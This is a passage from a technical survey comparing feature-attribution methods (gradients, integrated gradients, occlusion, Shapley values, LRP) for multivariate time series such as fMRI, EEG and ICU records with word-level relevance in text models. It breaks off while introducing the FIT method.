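# Localising feature importance in time: attribution for multivariate time series compared with word relevance in text

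## How a sequence classifier's inputs are scored

Feature attribution is the study of how much each input contributed to a given output of a trained model. Its methods come mostly from work on images and text. Attribution is harder for multivariate time series, which record several quantities (channels) over successive time steps, because a useful result must identify both a channel and a time step.

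Brain imaging is a typical case. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to identify which of two tasks a volunteer was doing from a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recording alone. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one task the volunteer guessed the numbers on hidden cards for money, and in the other they judged whether pairs of objects differed in shape or in texture. Each recording had 360 channels, one per region of the cerebral cortex, and about 43 time steps, so the network reduced some 15,500 numbers to one label. The label itself is of little interest, since the experimenters already knew which task the volunteer was doing. A neuroscientist wants to know which regions' activity led the network to that label, and when during the task.

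The recording is an array $X$ with $T$ rows, one per time step, and $N$ columns, one per channel. Each entry $x_{t,i}$, the value of channel $i$ at step $t$, is a *cell*, the smallest piece of input that can receive a score. The network computes a *class score* $S_c(X)$ for every class $c$. An attribution method takes one class score, usually that of the predicted class, and returns a *relevance map* $R$, an array of the same shape as $X$ in which $R_{t,i}$ is the score of cell $x_{t,i}$.

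Studies differ in which number they use as the class score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies attribution to recordings of people walking, starts from the raw output, before the softmax (the last operation, which turns the raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one). Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, explain the probability instead. The choice matters somewhat, since a cell can lower the probability of one class by raising the score of another. Some networks also make a new prediction at every step, as a hospital monitor might. The map then needs a second time axis, as Enguehard (2023) points out in *Time Interpret*, because a reading can strongly affect the prediction at one step and hardly affect a later one.

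### How early steps reach the output

A recurrent network reads one time step after another and keeps a running state. The usual variety is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose memory $c_t$ changes at each step by the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content from the current step, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ therefore scales whatever the memory kept from step 1 again at every later step.

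A temporal convolutional network slides learned filters along the time axis and stacks them in layers, usually with the gaps between the steps that a filter combines widening from one layer to the next. An early value therefore reaches the output through a few layers instead of passing through every later step. The path is even shorter in a transformer, where each step's internal representation is a weighted sum over the representations of all the steps. The network computes these weights, called attention, from the content of the representations.

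Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue against the common practice of treating attention weights, which the model already computes, as relevance scores for the inputs. An attention weight applies at a single point in the computation, and the representation it weights may already hold information from other inputs. A high weight on step 12 therefore need not mean that the values recorded at step 12 mattered. The methods below account for the whole computation from the input to the class score.

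### Six basic methods

The simplest score is the **gradient**, the rate at which the class score changes as one cell changes:

$$R_{t,i} = \frac{\partial S_c(X)}{\partial x_{t,i}}$$

The absolute value of the gradient for a cell is that cell's *saliency*. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps for image classifiers, and much of the later literature uses the term for any relevance map. This is unfortunate because the gradient has peculiarities that other scores lack.

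**Gradient times input** multiplies that rate by the value the cell actually had:

$$R_{t,i} = x_{t,i} \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(X)}{\partial x_{t,i}}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.

Both scores fail where the model has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but all of the climb happens before $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the output plainly depends on $x$. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $X'$ to the real input and multiplies the average by the distance the cell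 has moved:

$$R_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half the line and 0 over the other half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all cells add up to $S_c(X) - S_c(X')$, a property called completeness. The baseline stands for the absence of the input, and choosing one for a time series is itself a problem.

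**Occlusion** needs no gradients. It replaces one cell with its baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls:

$$R_{t,i} = S_c(X) - S_c\big(X \text{ with } x_{t,i} \to x'_{t,i}\big)$$

The idea goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where the researchers covered parts of a photograph and watched the classifier's output. Covering each cell separately takes one extra run per cell, or more than 15,000 runs for a single fMRI recording of the size above. Covering cells in groups takes fewer runs but changes the scores. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered an image with grey patches of several sizes, and only the scores from the larger patches identified the main subject.

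**Shapley values**, which come from game theory, average the change a cell makes over every order in which the cells could enter the input one by one:

$$R_{t,i} = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{(t,i)\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!} \Big[ v\big(A \cup \{(t,i)\}\big) - v(A) \Big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all cells and $v(A)$ is the expected class score when only the cells in $A$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. Two of the conditions are that the scores and $v(\emptyset)$ add up to the output, and that a cell's score never drops when the model is changed to rely on it more. With 15,480 cells, the number of subsets has more than four thousand digits, so nobody computes the sum exactly and practical versions estimate it by sampling.

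**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the class score and splits it backwards through the network. Each neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, built the method around conservation: the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the input cells again sum to the class score. An LSTM needs an additional rule because its gates multiply signals instead of adding them. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give all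 the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the ground that the gate already fixed how much of the signal got through.

These methods are old by the standards of the field but still in use. *TimeSliver* (2026), a proposal for time series, includes integrated gradients and several approximations to Shapley values among its comparison methods.

### A model small enough to check by hand

One example is a linear model whose input has two channels, A and B, and three time steps. The model multiplies each cell by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The baseline is zero in every cell.

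| Step | Channel | Value | Gradient (the weight) | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | B | −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The class score is 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 − 2 − 3 = 6. The last three columns agree because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a path doesn't change it, and removing a cell subtracts exactly its weight times its value from the score. LRP gives the same numbers, and Ancona and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for linear models in general. Shapley values differ only in their reference point. If the cells are independent, each cell's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so if channel A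 averages 4 in step 1, its score there is 0 instead of 8.

The gradient column differs from the others. Its largest entry is for channel B at step 2, where the recorded value was zero and contributed nothing. Summing the absolute values within each time step gives gradient scores of 2, 6 and 4, which rank step 2 first and step 1 last. The contribution scores are 8, 3 and 5, which reverse that order. This happens even though both calculations are correct and the model is very simple.

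The gradient measures *sensitivity*, which is how strongly the score would respond to a small change in a cell. The other columns measure *contribution*, which is how much the cell's actual value raised or lowered the score relative to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one of 100,000 dollars that grows by a factor of 1.05 and one of 1,000 dollars that grows tenfold. An extra dollar would earn more in the second, but the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. They call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global". Bastings and Filippova use "sensitivity" for the first kind and "saliency" for what is called contribution here.

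*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) reports the objection that multiplying the gradient by the input may make the explanation less faithful, because the input value is not part of the model. That objection is fair if the aim is to describe the model. But the neuroscientist is asking about one recording, so the answer has to take into account in some way what the volunteer's brain did at step 12.

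The contribution methods agree on linear models but can disagree on nonlinear ones. Suppose the score is the smaller of two cells, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each cell a half. Occlusion gives each cell 1, since removing either one reduces the output to zero, so its scores sum to twice the output. If the two cells are two moments in a recording, the methods give three different but defensible accounts of when the evidence occurred.

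### Scores with and without a sign

A signed score separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. In the table, both cells at step 3 lowered the class's score. An unsigned score gives only the strength of the evidence. Jang and colleagues observe that most recent methods designed for time series are unsigned, even though users typically want to find the inputs that supported the prediction. An unsigned score loses considerable information when there are two classes, because evidence against "card guessing" is evidence for the object task, and an unsigned map shows evidence for either task in the same colour.

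The gradient also has a sign, but it can differ from the sign of the contribution. Channel B at step 3 has a gradient of +3 and a contribution of −3, because a higher value would have raised the score but the actual value was below zero. Squaring the gradient or taking its absolute value removes its sign. Arras and colleagues compared squared gradients with LRP on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. They ranked the words of 2,210 test sentences by relevance to "very positive". The top ten by squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", whereas LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and its lowest scores went to words such as "forgettable" and "shame". The two methods also differ in what they measure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign.

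Condensing a map can also hide the signs of its scores. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) averages over all time steps to get one score per channel. For channel A in the table, this turns 8, 3 and −2 into 3, which loses the timing and the fact that the channel counted against the class at the last step.

### Faithful or merely plausible

The word lists from the film reviews match what a person would expect, which is evidence of LRP's *plausibility*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they consider plausible but unfaithful explanations possibly the worst kind. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that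 a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. A small experiment by Ancona and colleagues shows how such judgement can mislead. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which is a sensible clue, while occlusion gave a more scattered map that did not highlight the middle. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. At first, deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the network's output faster. Integrated gradients had the larger effect only after about 20 deletions, probably because occlusion tests pixels one at a time and integrated gradients better captures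 their joint effect.

Judging an attribution by eye can mislead, and with time series it is mostly impossible. A reader can see at once that "horrible" belongs in a bad review, but Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) note in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that human perception offers no such help with a multivariate series. In brain imaging, known anatomy helps somewhat, but it can mislead in the same way, because a map that highlights the expected region will look convincing to a neuroscientist whether or not the network used that region.

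No test directly measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to fail on some input, since an explanation simplifies the model and must leave something out. They propose grading faithfulness by degree for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and asking whether a method is faithful enough for its intended use.

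## One score per word, one score per channel and moment

A recurrent network receives both a sentence and a brain recording as an array of numbers. The network that Arras and colleagues explained receives each word of a film review as an embedding, a vector of 60 learned numbers. A sentence of 19 words, about the median length in their test set, becomes an array of 19 rows and 60 columns. The fMRI recordings described above had about 43 rows and 360 columns. An attribution method treats both arrays alike and returns a number for every entry.

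Ismail and colleagues point out that text researchers want a relevance score for each word, not for each feature of its embedding. Text researchers therefore combine each word's feature scores into one. A neuroscientist who did the same with each moment of an fMRI recording could still see which moments were important, but not which brain regions.

### Adding up a word's dimensions

Arras and colleagues collapse a row in the simplest way, by adding up the scores of its entries:

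$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{60} R_{t,d}$$

With LRP, the entries of the whole array sum to the class score (approximately, in the variant used), so the word scores do too.

Their heatmaps show these sums for single sentences. For the class "very negative", words such as "waste", "horrible" and "disaster" get positive scores, while "funny", "romantic" and "thrilling" get negative ones. The word "not" has no fixed score. It counts against "very negative" in a sentence that calls a film "not horrible", but in favour of it before "funny" or "good". This makes sense because "not horrible" softens a complaint, while "not funny" is a complaint. Since a word's score depends on its sentence, a list of words with fixed sentiment values could not reproduce these scores.

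The researchers also tested the scores by deleting up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, setting the deleted words' embeddings to zero. In sentences the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, and accuracy fell fastest when they ranked words by LRP. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first to see whether the network would correct its prediction, and accuracy rose most with LRP. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion here because they have no sign, so the lowest-scoring words are those with no influence rather than those that oppose the true class.

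### What a change of axes does to the scores

Adding up contributions is one of several ways to collapse a row into one score. Some researchers add up the raw gradients. Others take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which equals the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. Researchers also use the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of either the gradients or the contributions, which measures a vector's length and ignores its direction.

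The choice matters because the axes of an embedding are largely arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, and no position in the embedding is reserved for a particular meaning, such as politeness. Recoding all the embeddings and adjusting the next layer to match can also produce a network with exactly the same outputs.

Suppose a word has the embedding $x = (2, 1)$ and the model multiplies it by the weights $w = (1, -1)$. The two dimensions contribute 2 and −1, and the class score is 1. Now store every word as the sum and the difference of its two numbers, so that this word becomes $(3, 1)$, and change the weights to $(0, 1)$. The model still computes $x_1 - x_2$ for every word, but the contributions are now 0 and 1. The four ways of collapsing them give these results:

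| Word score | Original axes | Recoded axes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw gradients | 0 | 1 |
| L2 norm of the gradients | 1.41 | 1 |
| L2 norm of the contributions | 2.24 | 1 |
| Sum of the contributions (dot product) | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row stays the same, and it does so for any invertible linear recoding. If $z = Ax$ is the recoded embedding, the gradient $g$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top g$, and the two changes cancel:

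$$\big((A^{-1})^\top g\big) \cdot (Ax) = g \cdot x$$

Integrated gradients have the same property if one recodes the baseline along with the word. The basic LRP rule does too, because it divides each first-layer neuron's relevance among the words in proportion to such a dot product.

The norm of the gradients stays the same under fewer changes of axes, namely rotations. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this norm is the largest effect that a small nudge of fixed length to the embedding could have on the chosen output. It therefore measures sensitivity and has no sign. The norm of the contributions has no such exact meaning, and even a rotation can change it, because it depends on how the total is divided among the axes.

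### Which word score finds the right words

This argument favours the dot product, but experiments only partly support it. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, trained LSTMs to detect sepsis in synthetic clinical documents whose labels depended on known terms. They ranked the words in each document by the size of their scores and counted how many of the deciding terms ranked at the top. For one network, with 50 hidden units and 100-dimensional embeddings, the dot product recovered 50.2% of the terms, the norm of the gradients 38.2% and the sum of raw gradients 33.5%. The dot product also recovered the most terms for the three other network sizes. The sum of raw gradients often had the opposite sign to the dot product for the same word, because embeddings can contain negative numbers and the raw gradient does not account for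 them.

The result is reversed for transformers. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted marker tokens that decided the label in three text datasets and measured how often each method ranked the markers first. With BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, the norm of the gradients had a precision between 0.87 and 1.00, and the dot product between 0.29 and 0.59. With an LSTM and a single planted token, the dot product had perfect precision on all three datasets, while the norm ranged from 0.37 to 1.00. The researchers suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

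Averaging the raw gradients, which ranks words the same way as summing them, performed poorly on BERT, with precision below 0.5 throughout. Another team had used that average to look for single planted tokens in film reviews and found them only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. They also show one review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the norm of the gradients and the lowest from the dot product. A developer couldn't tell from these two scores whether the model relied on actors' names.

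In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) trained multilingual transformers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the word scores for English sentences with those for the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, because a faithful method should treat a sentence and its translation alike. The correlation was only 0.06 when each word's score was the average of its gradient-times-input contributions, which gives the same ranking as the dot product, and 0.72 when the score was their norm.

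Agreement between translations is weak evidence of faithfulness, even with a gap that large. A score that reads the activations of one layer, without following the computation to the output, reached 0.70 in the same test. Norms may agree across languages partly because they reflect stable properties of words, such as the size of their embeddings. When Zaman and Belinkov instead deleted the top-ranked words and measured the drop in the model's confidence, the average and the norm scored almost the same, at 0.295 and 0.315. They attribute the small spread to noise from the unnatural sentences that deletion creates.

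A word score that is unaffected by recoding can still highlight the wrong word. If the gradient poorly reflects what the word contributed, so will its dot product with the embedding. In transformers, the norm is often better at detecting influential words, but it can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

### Brain regions and EEG electrodes

Each column of an fMRI recording represents a named brain region. Suppose the numbers 2 and 1 are the activity of two regions at one moment, and the weights are again 1 and −1. The first region then scores +2, pushing the classifier towards "card guessing", and the second scores −1, pushing it away. These separate scores are the finding, since their total of 1 shows only that the moment slightly favoured card guessing. Recoding the regions into a sum and a difference, which was harmless for the word, would replace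 a result about two places in the brain with one about the difference between them.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, is a harder case. Electrical fields spread through the head, so each electrode records a weighted mixture of many sources in the brain. Each voltage is also measured relative to a reference that the researcher chooses, and changing the reference changes every channel. The axes of an EEG recording are therefore partly arbitrary, although each one still corresponds to a position on the scalp.

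Suppose two brain sources have activity 2 and 1. One electrode records their sum, 3, and another records their difference, 1. If a classifier uses only the second electrode, the electrodes get scores of 0 and 1, although the sources contributed +2 and −1. These scores correctly describe the classifier's use of its inputs, but they are misleading as a map of the brain, because the electrode that scores 0 also records both of the sources that mattered.

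Timing is more reliable than location here, so an EEG map can show correctly when the evidence occurred even if it shows the wrong place. The head mixes the sources almost instantaneously and in nearly the same way throughout a recording, so the mixing changes the values within each time step (a row of the array) but moves nothing between time steps. By the argument about word embeddings, the total score of a time step is therefore the same whether one computes it over electrodes or over sources, provided the sources reproduce the recording exactly.

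This protection covers only totals of signed contributions, not norms or absolute values. In such a total, two sources that contribute +2 and −2 at the same moment cancel out. The protection also fails if the recoding mixes time steps, as smoothing or converting to frequencies does.

### Samples, seconds and subwords

Another advantage of words as units of explanation is that a word usually means something by itself, whereas a reading of 0.7 from one brain region at step 12 means almost nothing without the readings around it.

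This difference is one of degree, since evidence in text can also lie in a combination of words. Bastings and colleagues cite work on review classifiers that mostly ignore the prose when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad film. Attribution became less accurate when they planted evidence that took two tokens instead of one. For the LSTM, the precision of the dot product fell from 1.0 to as little as 0.35.

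People can also mark the words that justify a label, and text researchers can compare an attribution map with those marks. Zaman and Belinkov used an English dataset in which annotators had highlighted such words, then generated highlights automatically for other languages and had people correct a sample of 30 sentence pairs in each of four languages. The automatic and corrected highlights agreed fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.68 for Arabic and 0.85 for Russian. Comparing a map with human highlights tests only its plausibility, and annotators could not mark individual channels and moments in a brain recording in the same way.

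A word also has a finite list of alternatives. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to score a token $p_\mu$ in a prompt $p$ by how much it raised the probability of the model's response $r$:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ with position } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

They calculate the lower probability by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns it at that position. A channel can take any value in a range, so a cell has no equivalent list of possible values. The model would also have to provide the probability of each alternative, which an ordinary time series classifier doesn't do.

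Unlike a word, a cell has an arbitrary size, which depends on the sampling rate. For example, a classifier might average one channel over a ten-second window in which the channel stays at 6. With one sample per second, there are ten cells, and each contributes 0.6 to a class score of 6. With two samples per second, there are twenty cells, and each contributes 0.3. Each cell's contribution halves, as do its gradient and single-cell occlusion scores, even though the signal, the classifier's rule and the output are unchanged.

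The total for each second is 0.6 at both rates, so relevance per second is more meaningful here than relevance per cell. The ten highest-scoring cells cover half as much time after the sampling rate doubles. If a hospital copies one daily blood test into 24 hourly cells, a classifier that averages over the day spreads the test's contribution over all 24, and each copy may rank below a less important heart-rate reading. The effect depends on the model, since a classifier that uses only the highest value in the window can keep its whole score on one cell at either rate.

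A milder version of the problem occurs in language models, because they often split a word into subword tokens. If a tokeniser divides "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", each piece gets only part of the word's score. Adding the pieces' scores again gives a score for the whole word. Zaman and Belinkov similarly match "8pm" with the German "20 Uhr" and add the scores of "20" and "Uhr" before comparing the two languages.

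Adding scores works well in text because word boundaries are clear. A time series has no such boundaries between events, so the analyst has to choose the units, such as fixed windows or the named phases of a heartbeat. A different choice can change which moment seems most important.

### Language models in 2026

Position can matter even in short texts. When Arras and colleagues divided their longer sentences into ten equal intervals, most of the relevance fell in the second half, perhaps because reviewers give their verdict at the end. The exception was relevance scored for the class "neutral", which lay mostly at the start and end of the sentence. Their network combined one LSTM that read forwards with one that read backwards, so these were the places where the two finished reading. The pattern for "neutral" therefore seems to reflect how the network reads more than how neutral reviews are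 written.

Current language models also take far longer inputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of LRP to study why Qwen3 models fail on standard benchmarks. Its inputs from GAIA2, which tests agents on long tasks, averaged 12,374 tokens, not far below the number of cells in the fMRI recordings. For each failure, Tan, Zhang and colleagues looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, and attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the input. They then summed over the hidden dimensions, as Arras and colleagues had done.

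One prompt was a request for a travel itinerary without commas. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) wrote a comma anyway, and the heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word clearly did. Tan and colleagues used heatmaps to find a likely cause for most of the failures they analysed in instruction following, agent tasks and coding. Many failures in mathematics stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the inner layers. In one, the model wrote a wrong digit while working out $(1.0175)^{20}$, and no word in the prompt explains that error. The results also come from a favourable selection of failures, because the researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17 to 41% of them, depending on the benchmark.

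Attribution is more complicated for generated text because each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, a method that follows relevance from the output back through a limited number of these intermediate tokens to the prompt. Without this step, a map may show only that the last sentence of an answer came from the sentence before it, which is true but not very informative.

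The closest parallel to a brain recording is a text whose evidence has no single location. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three tasks. The model completed factual statements in Known 1000, answered questions from a paragraph in SQuAD v2.0, and judged the sentiment of film reviews of 200 to 500 characters in IMDb. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability remained, then repeated the test keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The score is the second result minus the first, taken over a range of cut-offs, so higher is better.

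| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Several methods find the answer in SQuAD, where it is in one short span, but gradient times input does no better than chance on IMDb, where the sentiment is spread across the whole review. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering of methods on five other language models.

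Their own method starts from the vector for the correct answer at the output and carries it backwards through the network. It treats the attention weights and gates as fixed along some paths and approximates their changes along others. This gives each input position a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's embedding. The researchers credit the result on IMDb to following both kinds of path, those that carry content and those that control where it goes. They expect the method to be less faithful where parts of the network interact strongly, because it relies on linear approximations.

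Part of the drop on IMDb comes from the task. Removing tokens in random order left a score of about 84 on IMDb, compared with about 51 on SQuAD. This suggests that the remaining words in a review usually carry enough sentiment to give the right answer. When every line of a text makes the same point, no ranking can lower the score much. Still, the gap between 30 and 12 shows that the other methods missed a better ranking. A brain state that lasts for most of a scan would be a similar case, and methods that do well on questions with one-phrase answers may help little there.

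*DMDIntel* (2026) found a related weakness of integrated gradients in posts from HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. Masking the tokens the method ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy considerably, so those tokens mattered. But they were mostly explicit slurs and toxic keywords, and the method missed words that made a post hateful through context.

Researchers haven't settled on the best method for scoring tokens, partly because the tests have faults. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a popular test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its relevance score. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, and can do better on the test for that reason alone. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of tokens, and ran the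 corrected test on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method did well when the test removed important tokens. When the test kept only the important tokens, no method was consistently best.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more basic reason for the disagreement. It requires a faithful attribution to predict the effect of changing the input, for changes that produce inputs similar to the training data. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people care about larger ones such as removing a word. Methods that mask words fail the second unless the training data included masked text.

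Language models can even take a time series as input, in the form of text. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2, in its 1-billion-parameter version, series of two-digit numbers separated by commas and asked which earlier numbers influenced its forecast of the next one. Their influence score for the token at position $t$ is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2$$

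where $x_t$ is the token's embedding, $y$ is the model's last hidden state and $v$ is a direction that stands for the property to explain. One choice of $v$ explains the score of a particular next token, and another explains the whole predicted distribution. For number series they preferred a third, which explains how confident the forecast is, that is, how narrow a range of numbers the model considers likely.

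Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of series. The first came from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in which similar patterns recur without repeating exactly. The influential numbers were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, which fits the idea that the model forecasts by finding the best match in the past and continuing it. The second was Brownian motion, a random walk with no recurring patterns, where recent numbers had more influence than most earlier ones. The very first tokens also scored high, which they attribute to the "attention sink", the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the start of any input.

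These maps localise evidence in time, but they are case studies. Liu and colleagues tested their scores by removing tokens, but only on ordinary text, in a word-prediction task and a German-to-English translation task. In these tests, one of their variants significantly beat the best standard method in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations, often by a small margin. Nobody has yet shown that deleting the highlighted stretch of a number series changes the forecast more than deleting another stretch.

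The series also had only one channel, and LLaMA-3.2 has a separate token for every two-digit number, so one score per token was already one score per cell. A multivariate series written out in the same way would give each channel's value at each step its own token. Collapsing each token's embedding dimensions into one score would then preserve both the channel and the moment, because the token's position identifies both.

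## Four things "important at time t" can mean

Scoring every cell separately shows where in the recording each score belongs, but not what it measures. "Blood pressure at hour 17 was important" can be a claim about patients in general, a model, a change in the model's output, or a delay, and each of these claims can be true of a different hour.

Suppose a model in an intensive care unit reads a patient's vital signs and laboratory results every hour and updates its estimate of the risk that the patient will die within 48 hours. Part of one patient's record looks like this:

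| Hour | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 82 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 58 | 57 |
| Predicted risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pressure falls at hour 17 and stays low, but the risk doesn't jump until hour 20.

A clinical researcher may want to know *where the classes differ*, meaning the hours at which the records of patients who die are unlike those of patients who survive. They can find this by comparing many patients, without any model. For example, lactate, a sign of poor circulation, might be higher from hour 6 onwards in patients who die. A model can still make no use of lactate if blood pressure provides nearly the same information.

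An engineer auditing the model needs to know *what its output depends on*. The risk of 0.6 at hour 21 may depend on all five low pressures and nothing else. Another model trained on the same patients might depend on lactate instead and be just as accurate.

A nurse who gets an alert at hour 20 wants to know *why the prediction changed at that moment*. The pressure at hour 20 doesn't explain this well, because it was about the same at hour 19, when the risk was still low. Finally, whoever sets the alarms may care about *the delay between the evidence and its effect*, which is three hours here. A simple alarm on the pressure would have sounded at hour 17.

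Let $S_b$ be the model's score after step $b$. Dependence is the effect of a cell at step $a$ on a single score $S_b$, change is the difference $S_b - S_{b-1}$, and the delay is $b - a$. Class differences don't involve $S$.

Class differences are easy to confuse with dependence because neighbouring time steps are correlated. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example with two time steps, where the second value, $x_2$, is a multiple of the first, $x_1$, plus noise. One model outputs $\beta x_2$ and another outputs $\beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$. Knowing $x_1$ helps to predict the output of either model, but the first model never uses it. An analysis of the data alone cannot detect whether a model uses $x_1$. Brain scans add another source of confusion, because a region can be strongly active in both tasks without helping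 to tell them apart.

### When the whole recording has one label

The fMRI classifier described earlier gives one label after about 43 time steps. It makes no predictions before then, so the questions of when its prediction changed and how long an effect took to appear don't apply. The two remaining meanings are class differences and dependence. *TimeSliver*, for example, defines temporal attribution for this setting as two scores per time point, one for how much the point pushes the model towards the predicted class and one for how much it pushes the model away.

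One can feed the classifier the first 10 steps, then the first 11, and so on, and see when the right label appears. At best, this shows how early the classifier could have assigned that label, not how much step 10 contributed to the label of the full recording. The classifier was also trained on complete recordings, so its output on a fragment may mean little.

### FIT: which new reading explains the change

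Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed Feature Importance in Time (FIT) for models that update a prediction at every step. It scores a reading by how much of the latest change in the prediction that reading explains. For a channel, or set of channels, $S$ at step $t$, the score is

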